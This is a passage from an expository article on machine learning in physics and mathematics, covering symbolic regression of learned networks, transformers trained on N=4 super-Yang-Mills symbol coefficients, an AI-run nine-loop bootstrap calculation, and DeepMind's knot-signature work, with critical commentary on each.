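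The researchers built two of Newton's laws of motion into the network. It divides the total message that a body receives by the body's adjustable number, just as acceleration is force divided by mass, and it makes the messages between two bodies equal and opposite. It receives displacements instead of positions, so its predictions can't depend on where the solar system is. The researchers rotated the training data at random to encourage the same independence from direction. The network still had to find the masses and how the force depends on them and on distance.

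The learned masses were off by 9.1 per cent on average over ten training runs. PySR then tested more than a hundred million formulas on 500 values of the learned force. The formula with the best score was

F = −G M₁M₂ **r**/r³,

where **r** is the displacement between the bodies and G is a constant. This is Newton's law of gravity. When the researchers put the formula in place of the network's message function and fitted the masses again, the average error fell to 1.6 per cent. The largest errors were for bodies that hardly affect any others. Venus has no moon, for example, so its mass makes little difference to the accelerations in the data.

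The formula also predicted the orbits better than the network it came from, whose predictions drifted from the true orbits after several months. However, the data were unusually clean. They came from NASA's HORIZONS service, which calculates positions using a model that is fitted to observations and already includes Newtonian gravity.

### Distorted quantities

Forces were easy to recognise because they add up, so the messages had to be linear transformations of them. A network that learns a conserved quantity has no such constraint. Instead of the energy E, it may learn E³ or some irregular function of E, since these are conserved too. A latent variable can therefore contain the right information in a form that has no short formula.

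Wetzel, Melko and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symmetry Invariants and Conserved Quantities by Interpreting Siamese Neural Networks*, encountered this problem with Siamese networks, which compare two inputs using two identical copies of one network. Each copy turns its input into a single number, and the squared difference between these numbers determines the estimated probability that the inputs belong together. In one experiment, the inputs were pairs of events in space and time, and the network had to determine whether two observers moving at different velocities had recorded the same event. It classified 92 per cent of the test pairs correctly.

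To find out what the single number was, the researchers fitted polynomials to it. A weighted sum of the coordinates explained almost none of its variation, but adding squares and products explained 99 per cent. The result was close to

88(−t² + x² + y² + z²) − 60.

The expression in brackets is the spacetime interval, which all observers agree on. When every event in the data had the same interval, accuracy fell to 57 per cent, not much better than guessing. This suggests there is no other invariant to find, although a network too weak to learn one would give the same result.

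The experiment with a planet was less straightforward. The polynomial fit showed that the network had first learned the angular momentum. The researchers then gave all trajectories the same angular momentum, and a new network reached 99 per cent accuracy, but no polynomial gave a clear answer. They saw that the network's output followed the energy only after comparing it with known conserved quantities. When they added the missing term, 1/r, to the inputs, the fit produced the right formula. Someone who didn't already know the formula for the energy would have had no particular reason to add this term.

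### Fitting the direction of the gradient

Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, proposed a way around the distortion. It uses the same fact as the independence test in AI Poincaré 2.0, that a quantity and any function of it have gradients along the same line. If a network computes f = φ(g), where g is the quantity we want and φ is an unknown smooth curve that always rises, the chain rule gives

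∇f = φ′(g) ∇g.

The factor φ′(g) is a positive number, so it changes the length of the gradient but not its direction.

For example, the oscillator's energy E = ½(x² + p²) has the gradient (3, 4) at x = 3, p = 4, and E³ has the gradient (1,406.25, 1,875). Scaled to length 1, both become (0.6, 0.8). If the network learns a quantity that always falls as E rises, the scaled gradient is (−0.6, −0.8), the same as for −E.

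The search therefore uses only the network's gradients, not its output. The program computes the gradient at many states, scales each one to length 1, and looks for a short formula whose scaled gradients match. E and E³ match equally well, and the program selects E because it has the shorter formula.

Wetzel developed the method for classifiers, networks that sort inputs into classes. Patel and Wetzel (2025), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients*, extended it to latent variables and tested it on 12 Siamese networks. The networks had learned invariants of matrices, such as the determinant, as well as the energy of several one-dimensional systems, an angular momentum and the spacetime interval. Many of the latent variables were clearly curved functions of the true quantity when plotted, but the search still produced a correct formula in all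 12 cases.

Each search gave a list of formulas of different lengths, and Patel and Wetzel reported the one closest to the known answer, so their result is not a 100 per cent success rate in the usual sense. They observe that this formula was often the one at which the error dropped most sharply. Someone without the answer could also look for that drop, but they don't report how often that rule alone would have worked or how results varied over repeated runs. The 12 cases also don't include the planet's energy, which caused the trouble in 2020.

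A formula can match the gradients closely and still be wrong. For a spring whose energy includes an x⁴ term, one candidate contained exp(x²), which agrees with the true energy only up to the fourth power of x. In other cases the network had learned only a polynomial approximation, and the researchers had to sample a wider range of states to correct it.

### Networks made of curves

Another approach is to design the network so that its parts are easier to read. Training an ordinary network adjusts its weights and leaves its curves fixed. In a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, training adjusts the curves instead. Each connection applies its own curve to a single number, and the units only add the results. The curves are splines, which are polynomial pieces joined smoothly. Ziming Liu and colleagues introduced these networks in 2024 and tried them on knots, among other problems.

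For x² + p², such a network needs only two curves, both parabolas. A product takes two layers, because

xp = ¼(x + p)² − ¼(x − p)².

The first layer can use straight lines to form x + p and x − p, and the second can use parabolas to square them. After training, symbolic regression can replace each spline with a formula, as Kahlmeyer and colleagues describe. This is much easier than finding the whole formula at once, since each spline has only one input. People can also plot a spline and recognise a parabola or a sine by eye.

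A formula chosen to describe a curve may hold only in the range of the data. A pendulum's potential energy is proportional to 1 − cos x, where x is its angle in radians. For swings of up to ten degrees, the parabola ½x² differs from this by at most 0.3 per cent, so either formula would fit slightly noisy data. But the parabola describes the potential energy of a spring, and at 90 degrees it is 23 per cent too high for the pendulum.

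Different sets of curves can also produce the same function. If x and p are both positive, their product equals exp(ln x + ln p), so one trained network might contain logarithms where another contains parabolas. Finding a logarithm inside a network is thus not evidence that logarithms have a special role in the system.

### Learning the motion before the law

When recordings are noisy, learning the equations of motion first can help. *Automated Discovery of Conservation Laws via Hybrid Neural ODE-Transformers* (Doshi, 2025) describes a three-step method. First, a network called a neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE) learns the velocity at each state by producing whole trajectories and comparing them with the recorded ones. Next, a transformer, a network for sequences, generates candidate formulas symbol by symbol, and reinforcement learning rewards it for formulas whose values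 stay nearly constant under the learned motion. Finally, the method calculates a candidate's exact gradient and uses it with the learned velocities to check the candidate's rate of change at 10,000 states.

Doshi tested the method on simulated recordings with 2 per cent noise and counted how often it found the right formula.

| Conserved quantity | PySR | Transformer on raw data | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
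| Energy of an oscillator | 75% | 60% | 95% |
| Energy of a pendulum | 60% | 55% | 90% |
| Energy of a planet | 15% | 5% | 70% |
| Angular momentum of a planet | 20% | 10% | 80% |

The uncertainties are large. For the planet's energy, the hybrid's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 88 per cent. Much of its advantage comes from the first step, which smooths out noise that the other two methods had to handle directly.

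The final check tests a formula against the learned motion, which may be wrong. When the first network had learned a pendulum's motion badly, the program accepted 0.8(p² + q²) + 0.3 sin q, where q is the angle. On true trajectories this quantity varied by 15 per cent.

The check also seems too strict for the first network's accuracy. Doshi gives a rate of change of 10⁻⁶ as an example of the limit, but trained that network only until its mean squared error fell below 10⁻⁵, which means a typical error of about 0.003. If the learned velocities are about that inaccurate, even the true energy would drift far too quickly to pass. The experiments may have used a looser limit than the example.

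### How often does symbolic regression succeed?

Researchers test a program by generating data from known formulas and counting how often it recovers them. The success rate depends heavily on whether they count good fits or correct formulas. *SRCO* (2026) compares both for 120 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, counting a fit as good only if R² exceeds 0.999.

| Program | Good fit | Exact formula |
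|---|---|---|
| Operon (genetic programming) | 58.2% | 39.8% |
| SRCO | 48.3% | 23.3% |
| PySR (genetic programming) | 43.3% | 36.2% |
| E2E (pre-trained transformer) | 15.0% | 2.7% |

The gap between fitting a function and finding its exact formula can be much wider. In *Func-JEPA* (2026), PySR accurately fitted 64 noise-free samples of each function but found the exact formula for only 3 per cent of the functions. *MorphingNet* (2026) reports good fits for 97 per cent of 130 standard problems. But before a further simplification step, its typical formulas had 59 operations and 216 constants, making them hardly easier to understand than a small network.

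When the formula is short and the data are clean, the best programs almost always recover it. In *Improving Monte Carlo Tree Search for Symbolic Regression* (2025), two of them recovered each of 11 simple test formulas in at least 96 per cent of runs. Noise makes this much harder. *Beyond Error-Based Optimization* (2026) reports that PySR and another genetic program recovered almost no formulas once the data contained noise, probably because both minimise error and so fit the noise too.

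Exact formulas are hard to count because the same function can be written in many ways. *Coefficient Calibration as Selection Pressure in Symbolic Regression* (2026) reports that algebra software often fails to recognise that two formulas are equal, and therefore counts good fits instead. Kahlmeyer and colleagues compared formulas numerically at 1,000 random points, mostly far outside the range of the data, and got the same counts as with algebra software.

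Language models can propose formulas too, but they may only be reproducing famous equations from their training data. *LLM-SRBench* (2025) is designed to prevent this, with 239 problems built from rearranged physical laws and invented equations. The best method tested in April 2025 solved 31 per cent. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (May 2026) still found that every method it compared recovered the exact equation in fewer than 10 per cent of the 128 problems with invented equations.

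### Many formulas, missing functions and no formula

Finding a formula is harder still with real measurements, because there are often few of them. *Call for Action* (Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 programs on 12 small data sets from physics and astronomy. Only one program recovered an accepted law, Henrietta Leavitt's relation between the brightness and period of pulsating stars.

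One of the data sets contains Johannes Kepler's figures for six planets. Kepler's law states that a planet's orbital period T is proportional to a^1.5, where a is its distance from the Sun. The result closest to the law was

T = 1.98 tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78,

which fits almost perfectly (R² of 1.00 after rounding). Here T and a are in rescaled units, with an average of 0 and a typical spread of 1. The function tanh levels off, so the formula implies that no planet takes longer than about 40 years to orbit the Sun. Neptune takes 165. With six points, many formulas fit equally well, and the rescaling made matters worse by turning Kepler's short law into a longer one with extra constants.

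As with the Sparse Invariant Detector, a program can find only formulas built from the functions the user lists. Lemos and colleagues allowed only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, which was enough because they supplied the distance as an input. Pre-trained transformers can also be limited, less visibly, by the range of inputs used in their training. Kahlmeyer and colleagues found that three of them could recover x² from inputs in that range, but that success fell sharply when the inputs were shifted away from it.

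Some functions that a network can learn have no short formula. The period of a pendulum with large swings is a smooth function of the size of the swing, and a network can learn it easily, but no finite combination of powers, roots, exponentials, logarithms and trigonometric functions equals it. A symbolic regression program limited to these functions would return longer and longer approximations. Physicists also know no closed form for the coefficients of certain scattering amplitudes, which they use to calculate the probabilities of particle collisions. When no formula is known, a failed search doesn't show whether the formula is too long for the program to find, needs a function the program doesn't include, or doesn't exist.

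## What did transformers learn about the coefficients of scattering amplitudes?

A scattering amplitude is a function of the momenta of colliding particles. Physicists have calculated more than a billion integer coefficients for one quantity of this kind, but they still have no general formula. The coefficients are an unusually clean test for a neural network because the data contain no noise and each prediction is either right or wrong.

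### Loops, letters and words

Physicists usually calculate an amplitude as a series of corrections. Each correction is a sum over Feynman diagrams, which depict the ways the particles can interact. The diagrams in the L-th correction contain L closed loops, and the number of diagrams grows factorially with L. At the Large Hadron Collider, two gluons, the carriers of the strong nuclear force, can collide to produce a Higgs boson and another gluon. *AI for amplitudes* (Pagès, 2026) puts the current limit for this process at three loops, reached only in an approximation.

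The corresponding quantity in a simpler theory, planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory, is the three-gluon form factor, which physicists have calculated to eight loops. They used the bootstrap, a method that avoids diagrams and instead starts from a general expression with unknown coefficients, then imposes constraints until only one solution remains. According to *The Disordered Universe 2025* (2026), the constraints come from the expected type of function, its symmetries and its behaviour in limiting cases.

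The functions in question arise from repeated integration, and the symbol records what happens when one differentiates them again. For example, the derivative of (log x)² is 2 log x times the derivative of log x, so its symbol is the two-letter word xx with the coefficient 2. The form factor at L loops has words of 2L letters from an alphabet of six, a to f, each of which stands for a fixed function of the gluons' momenta. At one loop the symbol is

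−2 (bd + ce + af + bf + cd + ae).

The other 30 two-letter words have the coefficient 0. At two loops, six words, such as bddd, have the coefficient 8, six, such as bbbd, have 16, and the rest have 0. In the eight-loop symbol, about 1.67 billion of the 2.8 trillion possible words have nonzero coefficients.

The three gluons are interchangeable, which gives the symbol a symmetry. Replacing a, b, c, d, e, f with b, c, a, e, f, d leaves every coefficient unchanged, and so does swapping a with b and d with e. Together these moves generate a group of six transformations, the symmetry group of an equilateral triangle. These transformations turn bd into each of the other five one-loop words, so the one-loop symbol has only one independent coefficient.

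Most of the zeros follow from spelling rules. A nonzero word begins with a, b or c and ends with d, e or f. It never has a next to d, b next to e, c next to f, or two different letters from d, e and f side by side.

Linear relations connect the remaining coefficients. Four of the five-loop words differ only in their second and third letters:

| Word | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| cabcabdccd | 72 |
| caccabdccd | −88 |
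| cbacabdccd | −72 |
| ccacabdccd | 56 |

Adding the first two coefficients and subtracting the other two gives 72 − 88 + 72 − 56 = 0. The same relation holds for any four words that differ in this way, at any position and any number of loops. It follows from the fact that differentiating a function by two variables gives the same result in either order.

The bootstrap solves huge systems of such equations. Cai, Merz and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Transforming the Bootstrap* that each further loop roughly quadruples the numbers of unknowns and equations, so solving them takes at least 16 times as much computation. They hoped a network might find patterns that would shorten the calculation.

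### Predicting missing coefficients

Cai and colleagues trained transformers to output a word's coefficient from its letters. For the input cabcabdccd, for example, the correct output is 72, which the network produces as a sign followed by digits. The researchers did not supply the relations, the symmetry or the meaning of the letters. They trained the models on a random selection of the nonzero words at one loop order and tested them on others from the same order.

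For five and six loops they used all the nonzero words. The seven-loop symbol has 93 million of these, so they compressed it by keeping only the 7.3 million words with one of eight four-letter endings. All the other coefficients can be calculated from these words using the relations between word endings. They also trained on a compressed version of the six-loop symbol.

| Loops | Format | Share used for training | Accuracy on held-out words |
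|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Full | 62% | 99.5% |
| 6 | Full | 98% | 99.3% |
| 6 | Compressed | 97% | 99% |
| 7 | Compressed | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| 7 | Compressed | 41% | 94.9% |
| 7 | Compressed | 14% | 78.2% |

The results for the full symbols are less impressive than they look. Because of the symmetry, every nonzero word has the same coefficient as five others. With 38 per cent of the five-loop words held out at random, the chance that all five of a word's counterparts are also held out is 0.38⁵, or about 0.8 per cent. A network that had learned only the symmetry and memorised the training words could therefore score about 99 per cent. At six loops, with 2 per cent held out, it could score almost 100 per cent.

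Compression removes this symmetry and the simplest relations between endings, so the compressed tests are harder. A two-layer network large enough for the full six-loop symbol never exceeded 50 per cent accuracy on the compressed one, which required four layers. The accuracy of 94.9 per cent from 41 per cent of the seven-loop words is the best evidence that the networks learned something beyond the obvious symmetry.

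However, some simple equalities between coefficients remain after compression. Cai, Charton and colleagues (2025) prove in *Recurrent Features of Amplitudes in Planar N=4 Super Yang-Mills Theory* that replacing facbf with fbcaf inside a word leaves its coefficient unchanged, and that many similar replacements do the same or only reverse the sign. A network could therefore still answer some of the compressed test questions by recalling the coefficient of a related word.

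The researchers also trained small networks to tell zero from nonzero coefficients. At five loops, the networks classified 99.96 per cent of 10,000 test words correctly. But most of the test words with zero coefficients broke one of the spelling rules, which are easy to learn.

### Sizes before signs

The networks learned the sizes of the coefficients well before their signs. At five loops, a network that had processed 600,000 examples gave the correct size for 97 per cent of the test words but did little better than guessing on the signs. After three million examples, it had 98 per cent of the signs right. The delay was longer at six loops, where total accuracy stayed near 50 per cent from about six million to 12 million examples, with nearly all the sizes correct and the signs at chance level.

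During this plateau, the networks often predicted the same sign for most words. A network might predict a minus for 98 per cent of the words at one check and a plus for 90 per cent at the next, although the true signs are split almost evenly. These swings became smaller until the network had learned the signs.

Cai and colleagues separated the two tasks to find out whether the order mattered. A network trained only on sizes reached 97.7 per cent accuracy at six loops. Networks trained only on signs still did no better than chance after 30 million examples. The researchers conclude that learning the sizes may be necessary for learning the signs.

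They then examined how well the predictions obeyed the linear relations during training. For each relation, they generated 500 sets of six-loop words to which it applies. The relations fell into three groups:

- Some relations state that two coefficients are equal. For example, changing a word's ending from bf to bd never changes its coefficient. The networks satisfied these relations after a small amount of training, often before they had the right value for either word. When the predicted signs swung, both words in a pair usually swung together.
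- Other relations need coefficients of opposite sign. For example, the coefficients of two words that differ only in ending with cdd or cee add up to zero. The networks did not satisfy these relations reliably until they had learned the signs.
- The four-term relation from the table of five-loop words is a mixed case. In about 40 per cent of the sets, its terms form two pairs of equal coefficients, and the networks satisfied it early for those sets. For the rest they satisfied it late.

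More than 99 per cent of the nonzero words in these sets were also in the training data, so the experiment shows the order of learning but not how well the networks handle new words. It also gives little evidence that the networks use the more complicated relations. If all four coefficients are right, the four-term relation holds even if the network has not learned it. The equalities were the only relations that held while the predicted values were still wrong, which suggests that the networks had grouped words with equal coefficients before learning what those coefficients were.

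### From one loop order to the next

The networks failed on longer words, so they had not learned a rule for all loop orders. When the researchers trained on five loops and tested on six, or the reverse, accuracy was at most 3 per cent, and many of the outputs, such as "+++", were not numbers. Transformers often fail on inputs longer or shorter than those in their training data. Here the coefficients also grow quickly with the number of loops, so predicting six-loop coefficients requires producing numbers that never occur at five loops.

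Adding five-loop words to the six-loop training data helped, but less than adding more six-loop words. A network trained on 5 per cent of the nonzero six-loop words and an equal number of zeros reached 84.5 per cent accuracy on six-loop test words, half of which had the coefficient zero. Adding the whole five-loop symbol raised this to 94.6 per cent, and adding the same amount of six-loop data instead raised it to 97.7 per cent.

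Cai and colleagues also tried giving the network coefficients from one loop lower and no letters at all. They call this the strike-out experiment. Removing two letters from a word of 2L letters leaves a word that belongs to the symbol with one loop fewer. For example, the two-loop word aacf has six such parents:

cf, af, ac, af, ac, aa.

Deleting two letters from the word aacf leaves six one-loop parents, whose coefficients are 0, −2, 0, −2, 0, 0. From this list the network should predict the coefficient of aacf, which is 0. A six-loop word has 12 letters and therefore 66 parents. After removing repeated examples, the researchers trained on 757,500 lists and tested on 10,000. They then reduced or scrambled the lists to see what information the network needed.

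| Information from the five-loop parents | Accuracy at six loops |
|---|---|
| All 66 coefficients | 98.1% |
| 21, from striking out letters at most two places apart | 98.1% |
| 11, from striking out neighbouring letters | 94.3% |
| All 66, shuffled | 95.2% |
| 21, shuffled | 93.5% |
| All 66, without signs | 81.8% |
| Signs of all 66, without sizes | 93.3% |
| Signs of all 66, sorted | 0.8% |

The network still worked when the list lost either its order or the sizes of its numbers, but not when it lost both and only the number of minuses, zeros and pluses remained.

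This looks like a rule for getting from one loop order to the next. Cai and colleagues suspect that a closed formula exists, but they could not recover one from the network. They also suggest that the network may reconstruct parts of the original word and predict the coefficient from those, as in the earlier experiments. Striking out letters often creates a forbidden pair, which gives a zero, so the positions of the zeros carry information about the original word. Shuffling hides these positions, but the network still reached an accuracy of 95.2 per cent, which suggests that they aren't essential.

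The test lists may also have been too similar to the training lists. The researchers removed only exact repeats, which left 767,500 examples, about twice as many as the 391,570 words of the compressed six-loop symbol. Simple relations between word endings must therefore still link many examples, so a test word may have been closely related to one in the training data.

### What the embeddings show

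In these experiments, the network represents each letter by an embedding, a list of 512 numbers. Cai and colleagues treated the six embeddings as points and measured the angles of the triangles they form. If the embeddings share the symmetry of the symbol, the triangles abc and def must be equilateral, and abf, bcd and ace must all have the same shape. Every angle in these five triangles was within 3.7 degrees of 60 degrees at five loops, and within 1 degree at six loops. The researchers interpret both results as signs of the symmetry.

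A rough estimate, not from the paper, suggests that chance can explain the five-loop result. In 512 dimensions, two unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/√512, or 0.04. The end points of three perpendicular vectors of equal length form an equilateral triangle, and the small departures from perpendicular change its angles by about 2 degrees. At five loops, the largest deviations in the five triangles were between 1.5 and 3.7 degrees, about what six unrelated vectors would give. At six loops, they were between 0.5 and 1 degree, which would be unusual for unrelated vectors.

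The researchers also used principal component analysis to find the three directions in which the six points varied most. Six points can vary around their average in at most five independent directions. If the points are unrelated, the variance is nearly equal in all five, so three directions account for about 60 per cent of it, or slightly more because the method picks the largest three. The five-loop figure of 63.56 per cent is therefore no sign of structure. At six loops the figure was 81.76 per cent, and the points formed a slightly irregular octahedron.

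If the five measured triangles are faces of this octahedron, a lies opposite d, b opposite e and c opposite f. These pairs are never adjacent in a nonzero word, so the embeddings may reflect that rule as well as the symmetry. Triangles with two opposite corners, such as abd, would be a better test than the faces, because they have a right angle in a regular octahedron, whereas unrelated vectors give 60 degrees in both kinds of triangle. It is also unclear whether the six-loop data or longer training produced the octahedron, since the plotted six-loop network was trained for four times as long.

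### Formulas that people found

The 2025 paper by the same group looks for exact rules of the kind that the strike-out experiment had suggested. The researchers worked from the known coefficients and not from the weights of a network. One of their examples is the word that consists of a's followed by a single f. Its coefficients from one to six loops are

−2, 16, −384, 15,360, −860,160, 61,931,520.

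They looked this sequence up in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences and found it there apart from the alternating signs. For L of at least 2, the formula is

(−1)ᴸ × 2³ᴸ⁻² × (1 × 3 × 5 × … × (2L − 3)).

At four loops, for example, the formula gives 2¹⁰ × 15 = 15,360. It also matches the coefficients at seven and eight loops, which the researchers had not used to find it.

They then found formulas for words that start with any eight letters and continue with f's. Each formula is a polynomial in L multiplied by a product similar to the one above. The list contains 42,376 nonzero sequences, but the known relations reduce these to 261 independent combinations. For words with up to seven letters before the f's, at least one loop order was left over to check the polynomial. For eight letters, the data up to eight loops were only just enough to determine it.

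From these formulas the researchers derived rules that connect loop orders. For words that start with caa and continue with f's,

c_L(caaf…f) = (20 − 8L) × c_{L−1}(caaf…f) − c_{L−1}(af…f),

where c_L is the coefficient at L loops. The three-loop coefficients of caafff and afffff are −8 and −96, so the rule gives (20 − 32) × (−8) + 96 = 192 for caafffff at four loops. Both three-loop words are strike-out parents of caafffff. One comes from removing two f's and the other from removing c and a.

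But the parents don't always determine the coefficient. The coefficient of cdcaffff is −32, although all its strike-out parents have the coefficient 0. To get this number, the researchers had to go back two loops, to afff. Another rule needed parents made by striking out letters three places apart. The researchers note that this fits the networks' imperfect accuracy.

People found all of these formulas. The networks' results gave them a hint about where to look, which was that a word's parents contain most of the information about its coefficient. Pagès makes a similar distinction, listing the symmetry and the relations as learned by AI and the formulas as learned by human intelligence. Physicists already knew the symmetry and the relations tested in 2024, so the networks did not discover them.

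The formulas may help with the next loop order. Cai and colleagues confirmed up to seven loops that the formulas from lower loops, combined with known relations and one further constraint, determine all but one of the unknowns in the bootstrap. They have not derived the formulas from the theory. They suggest automating the search for more, possibly with symbolic regression. *Eight loop form factors, amplitudes and patterns in planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory* (Dixon and Li, 2026) reports similar patterns in another form factor.

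### A search that obeys the relations

A network that predicts each coefficient separately will almost certainly violate some of the relations. Velie, Jha and colleagues (2026) therefore impose the relations from the start in *Learning Scattering Amplitudes with Transformer Reinforcement Learning*. Their program begins with a known part of the symbol and uses the relations to work out what follows. For instance, it can calculate a coefficient that is the only unknown left in an equation. When the program can deduce nothing more, a transformer proposes values for another word, and the program fills in the consequences. A tree search explores the alternatives and abandons any that lead to a contradiction.

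In a test, the program completed a compressed five-loop symbol with 12,543 words from as little as 5 per cent of its coefficients. The completed symbol satisfied every relation and matched the published one up to a cyclic relabelling of the letters.

Much of this success comes from the relations that the designers supplied. According to Velie and colleagues, the relations alone filled in roughly 70 per cent of the words before the search began. Each value the transformer then supplied led at first to about three more. The program fills in coefficients step by step, while the bootstrap solves many equations together. Physicists had already used the bootstrap to determine the five-loop symbol without a network. The experiment does not show whether the transformer would help at higher loops, where solving all the equations requires too much computation.

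Velie and colleagues compare their 5 per cent with the 97 per cent that Cai's group used for training at six loops. The 2024 paper by Cai's group also reports 99.5 per cent accuracy at five loops after training on 62 per cent of the nonzero words, although Velie and colleagues incorrectly remark that it gave no five-loop result. At seven loops, training on 41 per cent was enough for 94.9 per cent accuracy, so 97 per cent was not a requirement. The new method still has an advantage, because its symbol is complete and free of contradictions.

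### Nine loops

In August 2026 Matt von Hippel, a science writer who used to work on scattering amplitudes, wrote on his blog, 4 gravitons, that he would start to worry about AI once it solved one of the field's outstanding problems. The post, *It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field* (2026), names the six-particle amplitude at nine loops as an example. On 25 September the AI company Anthropic announced in a guest post by von Hippel, *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026), that its model Claude had calculated this amplitude.

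Claude wrote and ran the code for the bootstrap, a method that physicists had developed over many years, whereas the transformers had predicted coefficients from examples. 张 (2026), in *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算*, an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, reports that two physicists at Anthropic started a publicly available model, Fable 5.1, with a single prompt and then only asked for progress reports every few hours. Over several days, the model calculated the symbol by two independent routes, each costing about $1,000 to $2,000.

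The two routes agreed on all of the more than 100,000 nonzero coefficients. This makes a random error unlikely, although the same model carried out both and could have made the same mistake twice. Lance Dixon of the SLAC laboratory and Stanford University, who had led much of the earlier work on these amplitudes, then verified the result independently. The files are public, so other physicists can check the coefficients without knowing how the model works.

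Anthropic paid von Hippel for the guest post. In *It Got to My Field* (2026), on his own blog, 4 gravitons, he writes that the company could suggest only light edits and that he signed no agreement with it. He had not seen the model's logs, but he found the account plausible because the problem has a clear recipe. He had expected the problem to need either a new technique or far more computing power, but it needed neither. At least 90 per cent of the computing cost went on running the language model rather than on the calculation. Another group obtained most of the result at about the same time with much less help from AI. *Antipodal Self-Duality for Generalized Fishnets from Integrability* (2026) cites both Claude's calculation and a separate data set of six-gluon symbols through nine loops.

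Antipodal duality connects the six-particle amplitude to the three-gluon form factor, the quantity on which the transformers trained. Roughly, reversing the words in the symbol of one and translating their letters gives the symbol of the other. The amplitude depends on three variables and the form factor on two, so the duality covers only a two-dimensional part of the amplitude. Dixon and Liu (2023), in *An Eight Loop Amplitude via Antipodal Duality*, used the duality to get the eight-loop amplitude from the form factor. Physicists have observed the duality in their results but have not derived it.

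If the duality also holds at nine loops, Claude's result would give the nine-loop symbol of the form factor, which Pagès still listed as unsolved in May 2026. It would also provide new data for testing the 2025 formulas, including those for words with eight letters before the f's. For the word of 17 a's followed by an f, the formula predicts the coefficient −68,015,672,524,800.

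## What have trained networks led mathematicians to find?

Cai and colleagues found their formulas by hand after a network's results suggested where to look. Mathematicians had already worked this way on other problems. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021) describes two projects in which researchers at DeepMind trained networks for mathematicians. András Juhász and Marc Lackenby worked on knots, and Geordie Williamson on permutations. Each project began with a suspicion that one kind of quantity determines another. The researchers tested this suspicion by training a network on computed examples, then used attribution to find the inputs that mattered most.

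### From knot data to a theorem

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space, like a tangled string with its ends glued together. Two knots count as the same if we can move one into the shape of the other without cutting it. Mathematicians tell knots apart by their invariants, which here means quantities that stay the same however the string moves. The signature is an invariant from algebra, an even whole number that we can calculate from a drawing of the knot. Other invariants come from geometry. For many knots, the space around the string has a natural curved geometry, called hyperbolic, which gives that space a definite volume. Juhász and Lackenby suspected that the geometric invariants contain information about the signature, but they didn't know which ones or how.

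Software computed the signature and a list of geometric invariants for a large sample of knots, and the DeepMind researchers trained a network to predict the signature from those invariants. The network was right for 78 per cent of held-out knots, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. When it was wrong, it was off by 2, the smallest error possible.

Attribution singled out three inputs, which all describe the region close to the string. The boundary of this region is a torus, the surface of a ring. It is flat, so we can cut it open into a parallelogram. One side, μ, goes once around the string, and the other, λ, runs once along it. If we write the sides as complex numbers and place λ on the real axis, we can describe them with three real numbers, λ and the real and imaginary parts of μ. A new network given only these three was as accurate as the first.

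Juhász and Lackenby then combined the three numbers into one, the natural slope:

slope = Re(λ/μ),

where Re stands for the real part. To picture it, start on the loop μ and walk across the torus at right angles to it until you meet μ again. You have covered one λ minus some multiple of μ, and that multiple is the slope. For the figure-eight knot, λ/μ is 2√3 i, so the slope is 0. The signature is also 0. Both have to be, because this knot is the same as its mirror image and mirroring reverses the sign of both quantities.

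In the data, the slope was close to twice the signature σ. The mathematicians conjectured that the volume limits the gap between them, so that for some constants c₁ and c₂ every hyperbolic knot satisfies

|2σ − slope| < c₁ × volume + c₂.

This conjecture was false, although several large data sets were consistent with it. The team constructed counterexamples using braids of a special form. Each full twist added to three parallel strands of a knot changes the slope by about 9 but changes twice the signature by only 8 on average. As we add twists, the gap grows without limit while the volume stays below a fixed bound, which the conjecture does not allow. Such heavily twisted knots are probably too rare in ordinary samples to show up as exceptions.

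The theorem that Juhász and Lackenby finally proved with their colleagues is

|2σ − slope| ≤ c × volume / r³,

where c is a constant and r is the injectivity radius, roughly half the length of the shortest closed loop in the geometry. Twisting creates a very short loop, so r shrinks and the bound becomes large enough to allow the gap. Attribution had ranked r among the most influential inputs after the first three, so it helped here too. A companion paper, *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (2021), also proves a bound that depends only on volume, after correcting the slope for short loops that link the knot an odd number of times.

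### Would simpler statistics have been enough?

Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, cite the knot project as proof that AI can guide mathematicians to connections they might overlook. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had objected to this kind of praise soon after the project became public. His *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021) argues that the network played a small role in the knot result and that a conventional statistical analysis would probably have sufficed. Davis thinks the network played a much larger role in the work on permutations, but one similar to what computers had done in experimental mathematics for decades.

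A 2024 study by Ziming Liu and colleagues gives Davis some support. They repeated the knot experiment with a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, in which training adjusts curves rather than weights.

| Model | Inputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original network, about 300,000 parameters | 17 invariants | 78.0% |
| Kolmogorov–Arnold network, about 200 parameters | 17 invariants | 81.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Arnold network | λ and both parts of μ | 78.2% |
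| Kolmogorov–Arnold network | Real part of μ | 65.0% |
| Kolmogorov–Arnold network | Imaginary part of μ | 43.8% |
| Slope formula | λ and both parts of μ | 83.1% |

The small network passes each of the 17 inputs through one curve, adds the results, and predicts the signature from the sum. Statisticians have fitted sums of curves like this since the 1980s, so finding the relationship did not require a deep network.

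The slope is also more accurate than either network, although it uses only three inputs. The networks had to approximate a ratio that the mathematicians wrote down exactly. Liu and colleagues fitted formulas to their own networks, but none of these formulas was both as short and as accurate as the slope.

Liu and colleagues also report that the original attribution ranked the imaginary part of μ highest, whereas theirs ranked the real part highest. The formula supports ranking the real part highest. Mirroring a knot reverses the sign of the signature and of the real part of μ but leaves the imaginary part unchanged, so the imaginary part alone can't determine the signature's sign. Juhász and Lackenby needed to know only which three inputs mattered, and both rankings identified them.

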